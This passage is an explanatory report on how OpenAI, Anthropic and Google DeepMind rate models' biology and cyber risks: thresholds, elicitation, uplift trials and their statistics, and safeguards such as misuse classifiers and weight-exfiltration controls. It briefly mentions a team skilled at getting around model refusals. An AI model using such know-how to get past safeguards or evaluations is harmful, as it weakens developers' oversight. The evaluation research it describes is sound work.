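# Why AI developers raised their ratings of dangerous biology and cyber capabilities

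## What does a developer decide when it rates a model's dangerous abilities?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each major new one to find out whether it could help someone cause mass harm. They then publish a separate rating for each domain, such as biology or cyber (breaking into computer systems), that gives their judgment of the results. When a rating is high, the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) all publish such ratings.

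The ratings rose steeply in under three years. In January 2024, after a trial with human participants, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift to someone planning a biological attack. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code, as High in biology and chemistry. At launch, it called the decision precautionary and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI went further in cyber in September 2026, when its post *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical, its top level, for the first time.

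In 2024 OpenAI estimated the size of an effect on biology, while in 2025 it asked whether it could rule out a capability, that is, show with enough confidence that the model lacked it. A developer could hold both views of a single model if it measured a small effect but did not trust its test to rule out a larger one. The change from "mild uplift" to High therefore does not by itself establish that models became more dangerous. Understanding what else might have changed requires knowing what goes into a rating.

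### From threat model to safeguards

A developer starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might do harm, what resources they have, and which steps a model would help them with. The developer uses this account to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and setting each threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

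The developer then tests the model. Testing can include elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Testers may write better prompts, let the model make many attempts, or give it a scaffold (software that supplies tools and memory). They may also use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Elicitation matters, according to Google DeepMind, because attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than the company put into assessing it. The research nonprofit METR compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found commitments to elicitation in seven.

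Next, the developer has to compare the results with the threshold, which is hard because they measure different things. A test might show that a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, while the threshold concerns whether the model could significantly help a would-be attacker. Google DeepMind handles this by setting lower alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach the real threshold before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts judge how close it is to the real one. If they find that it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, the company may reset the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the alert threshold was set in the wrong place, but it also means that the same score can trigger a review one year and not the next.

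The developer then publishes its rating, usually in a system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), and applies the safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, its stricter set of protections, it ran classifiers that screen prompts and answers for weapons-related content and paid outsiders to look for ways around them. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying such a large file would take long enough for the company to catch the thief. These measures use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, even when the rating is precautionary, meaning that the developer gave it because it could not rule a capability out.

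Developers rely on judgment at nearly every step when they rate a model's dangerous abilities. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without specifying a measurable condition. Some of these policies have since changed, but Google DeepMind still acknowledges in its current policy that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

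Informed people can also read the same evidence differently. This happened with automated AI research, another domain where Anthropic uses thresholds. METR saw extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Days later, Anthropic declared that a threshold in that domain had been met. According to a company filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it did so because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models.

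### Four kinds of test

Knowledge questions are the cheapest kind of test and the easiest to repeat. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a typical set of 322 questions that PhD-level virologists use to test practical knowledge of virology lab work. If a model does badly on such questions despite good elicitation, it probably cannot coach anyone through the work. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model that can explain why an experiment failed may not be able to help a beginner fix it. Once models score close to experts, developers can no longer take any reassurance from the results. Zhang reports that by August 2025 the best models were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance on one test of tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

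In an agentic task, the model uses tools to complete a task over many steps. The standard example in cyber is the capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking exercise in which the model must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. Success is strong evidence because the model has done the task itself, though practice systems are often simpler than a defended network. Failure is weaker evidence because the cause may be a poor scaffold or a small token budget (the amount of text the model may process and produce on one task). The result also depends on the number of attempts allowed. A tester can count a task as solved if any one of five attempts succeeds, or any one of a hundred, and Zhang asks which better matches the time and money a real attacker could keep spending. In biology, agentic tasks cover only the work done on a computer.

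In red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries. They can assess abilities that no answer key covers, such as whether a model can tell a promising experimental plan from a hopeless one. According to Zhang, the experts who worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 considered it a force multiplier for research but thought it could not produce truly novel insights. The results depend heavily on who the experts are and what resources they get, and a virologist is not well suited to judging how much a novice would have understood from the same answer.

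Most biology thresholds concern how much a model helps people, and uplift trials come closest to measuring this. Researchers give one group a model, leave a comparison group with ordinary resources, and measure the difference. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which a team from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley had novices work on biosecurity knowledge tasks. Those with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. That is a large effect, but the tasks were written, so it does not establish that the same people could have succeeded in a wet lab, where they would handle real biological materials. Results also depend on the participants, the time allowed and the tasks. Trials are also slow. The models in this one included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both from the spring of 2025.

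All four kinds are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but, in words that Zhang quotes, "cannot show that it is safe". Strictly speaking, this is right, because a model that failed a test might have succeeded with more effort. In practice, the difficulty depends on how close the model is to the threshold. If it fails the easy steps, it is far from the threshold, and the developer can rule out the capability with some confidence. Near the threshold, the developer loses that confidence and has to decide what to do about its own doubt.

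### The three policies as they stand

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and covers three areas, including cybersecurity and a combined area for biology and chemistry. OpenAI rates a capability High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI must secure a High model before deployment and a Critical one already during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides, The Decoder reported. The framework contains very little about the tests themselves, as a critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out. In *OpenAI is rewriting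 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds to Astra two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which reached version 3.4 in July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in Anthropic's system cards. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a known kind of weapon with catastrophic potential. The upper one concerns novel weapons. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for both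 thresholds, covering a wider range of uses for the upper one. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Zhang found no description of a cyber attacker in the spring 2026 versions of Anthropic's policies. The company now publishes regular risk reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes these reports but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

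Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. Its main thresholds, called critical capability levels, include one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for cyber. A model reaches the weapons level when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale". The company has now added a lower threshold, called a tracked capability level, for harm that would be significant but not severe. Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI, whereas Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the update an improvement that still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

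### Ability, score and line

A rating therefore depends on three quantities: the ability a model has, the ability its tests bring out, and the line the developer draws. A little notation helps to keep them apart. Let *a* be the model's real ability and *g* the part of it that the tests miss, so that the tests show *a − g*. Let *L* be the threshold in the policy and *m* the margin the developer allows for its own doubt. The developer gives a high rating when

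*a − g ≥ L − m*.

A higher rating in a system card does not alone show whether the tests improved, the model became more capable, or the developer became more cautious. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the threshold for a high rating is 80 and the developer subtracts a margin of 10, so a score of 70 or more is rated high. A model with a real ability of 72 takes tests that underestimate it by 20 points, so it scores 52 and is rated low. Better tests that underestimate it by only 2 points would raise its score to 70 and its rating to high. A new model with a real ability of 90 would also score 70 on the old tests and be rated high. If the developer became more cautious and widened its margin to 30, a score of 50 would be enough, and the first model would be rated high with its original score of 52.

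The margin is easy to overlook because a developer can change it without rewording the threshold. Under the RSP of May 2025, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed it. OpenAI reasoned similarly about Astra at first. On 7 August, it explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was taking precautions because it could not rule out Critical capability. By 1 September, after more tests, it believed that Astra had met the threshold.

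These quantities correspond to three explanations for the higher ratings: the early tests missed abilities that models already had, the models improved, or the standard of judgment changed. Testing each explanation requires a different comparison.

Retesting the same model with better prompts, better tools or a larger computing budget can show whether early tests missed something. If the model does far better, the original test suffered from under-elicitation, meaning it failed to draw out abilities the model already had. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. Some of today's scaffolds did not exist in 2024, however. An old model that succeeds only with one of those had the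 ability in some sense, but its testers could hardly have found it.

A developer can measure improvement across successive models by giving each the same test, with the same questions, tools, budget and scoring. A higher score then suggests that the model itself improved. The comparison can still mislead if the questions have leaked into a newer model's training data, or if older models already score too high for the test to show further progress.

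When two models have similar scores but different ratings, that is evidence that the standard changed. The comparison works best within one company, because developers have different attackers in mind. Zhang's survey of the twelve policies lists Amazon's "non-subject matter expert", OpenAI's novice with a basic relevant technical background and Microsoft's people with doctorates, so the same score could be above one company's threshold and below another's. Even within one company, the published scores may not explain a rating, because the developer may have relied on results it kept private.

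GPT-4 and ChatGPT agent meet none of these conditions. Between the two announcements, OpenAI built a newer model, gave it a browser and a terminal, rewrote its framework, and switched from measuring an effect to asking whether it could rule one out.

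## Why did developers report no meaningful biological uplift in 2023 and 2024?

The early assessments found small or unclear effects, and the main experiments were too small to tell a modest effect from none. Few concluded that models gave no help at all, though headlines and summaries often shortened the findings to "no uplift". In 2023 Anthropic described a small but growing risk, and in January 2024 OpenAI reported a mild uplift that it could not confirm statistically. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, compared attack plans written with and without a model. They found no clear difference, but warned that their study could have missed a small one.

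### Expert red-teaming in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before it had a scale for rating dangerous abilities. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes how more than 50 outside experts tested the model in fields that included biological, chemical and nuclear risk. Their tests covered several versions, including an early one with few safety measures. Weapons proliferation was one of the twelve risk areas OpenAI listed. The company reported that GPT-4 without safeguards could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities, and warned that people seeking weapons might gain from combining the model with web browsing and open-source tools. OpenAI did not assign the risk a level.

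Lauren Kahn, one of the weapons specialists, found the procedural detail of GPT-4's answers "a little bit novel" but not alarming, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). She regarded the model as one more tool for malicious people who would exist without it. The exercise could not show how much uplift GPT-4 gave, because nobody had rigorously compared the speed of working with it against other ways of finding the same information.

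Four months later, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reported more concern. Over six months, Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tested its models through a secure interface without the monitoring used on its public product. They found that the models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied but frequent in some, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone, and could enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It thought both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and worried that the risks could become real within two to three years.

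That forecast pointed to the period between July 2025 and July 2026. The precautionary decisions on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and ChatGPT agent in July 2025 roughly fit that timing, but they are weak confirmation, partly because Anthropic was in effect judging its own prediction. The forecast does show that at least one developer expected to raise its assessment well before it did so.

Anthropic considered the detailed findings too sensitive to publish, so outsiders could not check how often the expert-level answers appeared or how dangerous they were. The research also had no comparison group. Anthropic said the next step was for researchers to measure repeatedly how much faster people could work towards harm with a model than with, for example, a search engine.

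### RAND's comparison of attack plans

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran a comparison of this kind in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, using models available in the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups in four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an attack plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models.

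Eight judges, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored the plans for feasibility on a 9-point scale. The researchers combined the biological and operational scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, so that a plan with sound logistics but unworkable biology would not get a decent overall score.

The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 points and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. The gap had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans earned a satisfactory score.

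From these results, Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models they tested. The low scores lend this some support, since eight teams worked with a model for weeks and none produced a sound plan. Less reassuringly, the researchers also suggested that their participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, or that the design of the exercise may have got in the way. They did not measure how far the task exceeded the models' capability, so the study gave little indication of how long its conclusion would hold.

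Refusals also complicated the comparison. One of the two models declined so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary search. The researchers added a team experienced in getting around refusals, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all. Judging by its chat logs, the team seemed to owe this score to careful reading of the scientific literature and little to the model. The judges also scored its plan without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Two other teams, with little knowledge of biology or language models, came last and third from last among all 15 despite having a model, so who was on a team seemed to affect its score more than which tools it had.

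Such large differences between teams make it hard to isolate the effect of a model. The scores for the twelve main teams imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The experiment therefore could not rule out a gain of 0.8 points, which would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, or roughly from "significant flaws" to "multiple flaws" on the judges' scale.

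Mouton and colleagues estimated that their sample could detect a change of approximately 1.0 point. That is somewhat generous, because 1.0 is the gap at which a result would only just reach significance. The study would miss a true effect of exactly that size about half the time, and the true effect would have to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and urged continued monitoring. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argued that newer models did raise the risk.

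### OpenAI's trial with 100 people

OpenAI ran the largest trial of the period, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional wet-lab experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group access to both GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half access to the internet only.

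Each participant worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks around different biological agents and processes so that no participant would learn a complete process for creating a threat. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the median participant finished in about three.

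OpenAI used five measures. Graders who did not know which answers involved GPT-4 scored each answer for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it gave the necessary details) and innovation. The company also recorded how long each task took, and participants rated its difficulty.

On a 10-point scale, experts with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. The average gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Innovation scores were low in every group, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model saved time or made the tasks feel easier. None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

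The company also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it chose as a sign of increased concern. More people with GPT-4 reached that level on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant. On the formulation task, four of 25 experts with the model reached it, compared with one of 25 without. With such low counts, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the model about one time in six (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples).

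The trial may have exaggerated GPT-4's effect on completeness, because language models tend to write long answers, whereas people who search the internet do not note down every detail they find. Other features could have concealed help. GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools, and students used the standard version, which sometimes refused to answer. Experts used a research version that did not refuse, so their larger gain may partly reflect the version as well as their training. The accuracy scoring was also harsh. In his review of the RAND and OpenAI experiments, Walsh (2024) pointed out that a participant who missed an early step lost credit for all the correct steps that followed, and could score the same as someone who had found nothing.

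OpenAI wrote in its summary that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift", and that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive. These statements are hard to reconcile, because "at most" sets an upper limit on the effect and an inconclusive trial does not establish a tight one. Elsewhere on the same page, OpenAI was more careful, writing that access to the research version may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, and that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

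### The argument over the correction

When researchers run many tests, some will look significant by luck. At the usual 5% threshold, 25 independent tests of a useless tool would produce at least one false alarm about 72% of the time. To guard against this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 25 tests, the threshold for each would be 0.2%.

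OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, because it would not have needed to correct for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, centred his criticism on this footnote. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies that try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. He thought OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and that one test should have answered it. He concluded that OpenAI had underreported the risk by correcting anyway, probably by accident.

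He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if each task were a coin toss. That calculation overstates the evidence because the same people did all five tasks. If chance had put slightly stronger experts in the GPT-4 group, that group would probably have led on several tasks at once.

Marcus's main point is stronger. Accuracy was the natural primary outcome, and OpenAI put it first in its summary. But the company had not announced in advance that total accuracy would decide the matter, and three of its five measures showed no benefit. A correction should discourage choosing the most favourable measure after seeing the results. Marcus called for a larger trial with experts and a single preregistered test, which would have removed the dispute.

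Walsh reported that other critics had raised the same objection. The headline depended on the correction, but the measured gain was 0.88 points with or without it.

OpenAI had already conceded that in a test meant to warn of danger, false negatives are "potentially much more costly" than false positives, because they make the warning unreliable. Researchers usually worry most about false positives, which are claims of an effect that does not exist. OpenAI nevertheless used a method that made false negatives more likely, and left the choice of a better one to future work.

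OpenAI also had a reason for limited concern that did not depend on the statistics. It found that dangerous biological information was more accessible online than it had expected, yet bioterrorism remained rare. It inferred that the main obstacles were probably access to a laboratory and practical expertise. If so, even a real gain of 0.88 points on a written task might make little difference. Marcus replied that even a slight increase in the odds would matter, because one success would be enough for a catastrophe, and that no one could predict from a weak result for GPT-4 what GPT-5 would do. The two sides disagreed about whether better information would bring an attacker much closer to success. Neither the RAND study nor the OpenAI trial could resolve this, because both ended with written answers. Researchers tested the question in wet labs only later.

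### What 25 people per group could show

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two equal groups, the smallest effect that meets this aim is approximately

*d* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) × √(2/*n*)

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average, and *n* is the number of people in each group. *z*₁ depends on the significance threshold and is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%, which looks only for improvement. *z*₂ depends on the desired power and is 0.842 for 80% power.

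With 25 people per group, the smallest detectable effect is (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/25), or about 0.70 standard deviations. An effect that large would put the average person with GPT-4 ahead of roughly 76% of the people without it.

The correction for multiple comparisons increases the smallest detectable effect. OpenAI did not state how many comparisons it corrected for, but five tasks with five measures each would make 25, for example. At the resulting threshold of 0.2%, *z*₁ rises to 2.878 and the smallest detectable effect to about 1.05 standard deviations. To have an effect that large, GPT-4 would have to lift the average user above about 85% of the comparison group.

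To convert this into points on OpenAI's scale, we have to assume how much scores vary. Suppose scores on a single task have a standard deviation of 2 points, and GPT-4 really adds 0.88 points, the experts' average gain.

| | No correction | Correction for 25 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Significance threshold | 5% | 0.2% |
| Smallest effect detectable with 80% power | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points | 46% | 9% |
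| People needed per group for an 80% chance | 64 | 143 |

On these assumptions, a trial with the correction would miss a real gain of 0.88 points on a given task about nine times out of ten. The students' gain of 0.25 points would be harder to confirm, requiring nearly 800 people per group even without the correction. Adding up the five task scores cancels some of the noise in each person's results, which helps explain how total accuracy could reach significance when the separate tasks did not.

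A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with an effect large enough to matter. To rule out a meaningful uplift, OpenAI would have had to set a threshold for how large a gain would be meaningful, then show that the plausible range for the true gain ended below that threshold. It had not set one, and wrote that it was not yet clear what increase in access to information would be dangerous.

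If the footnote refers to the experts, and their result only just reached significance, a 90% confidence interval would run from about zero to about 1.8 points out of 10. The trial did not establish whether a gain of 1.8 points would help a real attacker.

### From "mild" to "none"

Much of this uncertainty disappeared as the findings spread. RAND's abstract said that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, which at least limited the claim to measurable change. Walsh quoted a blunter conclusion from the time of the report's release, that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". He thought this might overstate the result, because the researchers had studied only planning. He had the same doubt about OpenAI's phrase "biological threat creation", because the company's trial tested access to information and nobody in it created anything.

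Forum posts and news headlines simplified the RAND and OpenAI findings further. An online forum's summary of the RAND study was titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*. A companion post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, included the caveat that the trial could not detect small effects. The news item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* described GPT-4 in its subtitle as "no more risky than online search", but the story described it as barely more helpful than the web. Semafor's headline, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, was closer to OpenAI's report.

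Saying that developers found no meaningful biological uplift in 2023 and 2024 makes the 2025 ratings look like a reversal. The original reports were less definite. They included a possible mild effect in experts, a RAND experiment that could not rule out a moderate improvement, and a warning from Anthropic that the risk was growing.

### The ratings of 2024

Under the *Preparedness Framework* then in force, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or lower.

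OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats. OpenAI had again randomly assigned experts and novices to groups and given them questions on the same five stages. This time some participants had the internet, some had the ordinary GPT-4o, and some had a research version that did not refuse. The new design could separate the model's knowledge from the effect of its refusals, which the GPT-4 trial had not clearly done for students.

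However, OpenAI showed the pass rates only in a chart, without the detailed statistical discussion that had let outsiders debate the GPT-4 results. It also reported that GPT-4o correctly answered 69% of a set of questions on tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting when OpenAI took the consensus of ten sampled answers to each question. OpenAI concluded that the model did not advance the ability to create biological threats enough to reach Medium, so a Low rating did not rule out some uplift.

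Other developers reached similar conclusions using different methods. Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 under ASL-2, the level below the one it later applied to Claude Opus 4. In July, Meta reported in its Llama 3 paper that people who planned fictional chemical or biological attacks with the model's help did not do significantly better than those with only the internet. As with RAND's and OpenAI's results, the lack of a significant difference did not establish an upper limit on how much the model might have helped.

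OpenAI was the first developer to raise its rating. In September 2024 it released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and rated it Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It had found that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered the added risk limited because these experts already knew a lot, and people without training would still lack the laboratory skills. It kept the Medium rating for the full version in December, seven months before it treated ChatGPT agent as High.

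## What led developers to treat models as high risk for biology in 2025?

Anthropic and OpenAI raised their ratings in 2025 because test results had come so close to their thresholds that they could no longer show that their models were unable to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Neither company claimed that a model could do so. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company "could not rule out the need" for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explained that successive models had each improved a little, and that these improvements might together have taken ChatGPT agent past the threshold. Google DeepMind reported a warning about one Gemini model in August, then judged a later one to be below its threshold.

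| Model | Date | Biology rating | Main tests and scores | Stated reason | Did the developer claim the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | ASL-2 | Some improvement on proxy tasks for weapons work | Sufficiently far below the threshold | No, ruled out |
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Several biology tests near the High level | On the cusp of High | No, judged just short |
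| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High | o3 scored 43% on repairing lab protocols (median expert 42%) | Still on the cusp of High | No, judged just short |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 | Weapons-acquisition plans scored 63% with the model and 25% without | Clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the need for ASL-3 remained open | No, not ruled out |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High | Between 63% and 80% on tacit lab knowledge, below 42% on lab protocols | Small improvements adding up | No, not ruled out |
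| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert threshold reached | Detailed technical knowledge in some weapons scenarios | Possibly near the main threshold | No, a warning only |
| GPT-5 (thinking version) | August 2025 | High | Written tests and expert assessment | Precaution, as with ChatGPT agent | No, not ruled out |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Main threshold not reached | Accurate and occasionally usable answers, mostly incomplete | Too little help for attackers with modest resources | No, ruled out |

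### Anthropic's warning and the Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic had signalled the change three months before making it. Its weapons threshold was then called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and was much like the later CB-1. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it judged the model far enough below this threshold to keep the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. But the model had improved on proxy tasks, which stand in for steps of weapons work that are too dangerous to test directly, and Anthropic warned that its next models might soon be near or over the threshold.

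After that launch, Anthropic decided to put stronger safeguards on its next, most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted them running before a model required them, and it expected to need practice refining them. Anthropic had therefore largely settled how it would release Claude Opus 4 before it knew how the model would score, so the ASL-3 decision is weaker evidence of danger than it looks.

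The test most clearly relevant to the threshold was an uplift trial that Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported that the average was 1.70 times the control score with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4.

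Anthropic had used a simple model of how uplift adds to risk to set two limits for the ratio. It considered the risk acceptable at 2.8 or lower, and significantly higher at 5 or more. Claude Opus 4 was below the lower limit, which it would have exceeded if the people using it had averaged more than 70%. But Anthropic considered the result close enough to that limit that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

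The trial's imprecision supports that reading. Anthropic gave each of the two averages a margin of 13 percentage points. The ratio would be only 1.3 if the true averages were 38% for the control group and 50% for the model group, and 6.3 if they were 12% and 76%. Those extremes would require large errors in opposite directions, but even much smaller errors would move the ratio across 2.8.

If uplift is the ratio of the two average scores, this trial could not have reached the upper limit, the fivefold gain that Anthropic associated with significant risk, however good the model was. The control group averaged 25% and nobody can score above 100%, so the ratio could be at most 4. The ratio is also sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had averaged 35%, the other group's 63% would have counted as an uplift of 1.8, well inside the acceptable range.

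A gain of 38 percentage points is still large, and far larger than any OpenAI measured with GPT-4. The two trials used different tasks and scoring, so their results cannot be used to calculate a rate of improvement. Anthropic's trial also assessed only written plans, like the earlier RAND and OpenAI experiments.

Anthropic had other reasons for doubt. Some of its outside red-teamers reported that Claude Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. The company also found that the model was better at tasks about acquiring viruses and at using tools in long pieces of work.

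Long pieces of work mattered because Anthropic expected a model to add to the risk mainly by helping many times over a long period. After consulting biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, the nonprofit SecureBio and elsewhere, it had concluded that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often fails, and tends to include steps where people get stuck. So Anthropic built its new filters to stop people from getting long chains of assistance, and did not aim to block every commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. At first the filters covered only biological weapons.

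Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under ASL-2. It had found that this model's improvements were more modest and did not approach the ASL-3 threshold. The different treatment suggests that test results affected the safeguards, but does not prove it, because Anthropic's earlier plan had covered only its most advanced model.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was still evaluating whether the model had reached the threshold for the protections it applied. It explained that these evaluations take longer as models approach a threshold, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below it. Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, ASL-4.

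### OpenAI's path from "on the cusp" to High

OpenAI's warnings also began in February 2025, in its system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web over many steps and writes long reports. OpenAI gave the tool the same Medium rating as o1. But it wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected models to gain this ability soon. It repeated the warning in April with o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it judged to be below High.

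In one of OpenAI's April tests, o3 scored about as well as experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, but the measurement was uncertain. OpenAI had taken questions about common laboratory protocols, inserted serious errors, described the failed experiment that would follow, and asked how to fix it. A version of o3 with web access and no refusal training scored 43%, while the median among 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience was 42%. By July, OpenAI had done more to remove answers that the model could have found online, and o3's corrected score was below the expert median.

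In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. It described the safeguards it was preparing and argued that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. Like Anthropic, it said which way it expected to decide before the model in question was ready for release.

That model was ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched on 17 July. OpenAI listed seven kinds of biology evidence for it. Four were written tests, and none was a controlled trial like the one OpenAI had run on GPT-4.

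| Written test | What it covered | Human comparison | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Sensitive information on the five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Above 20% at every stage |
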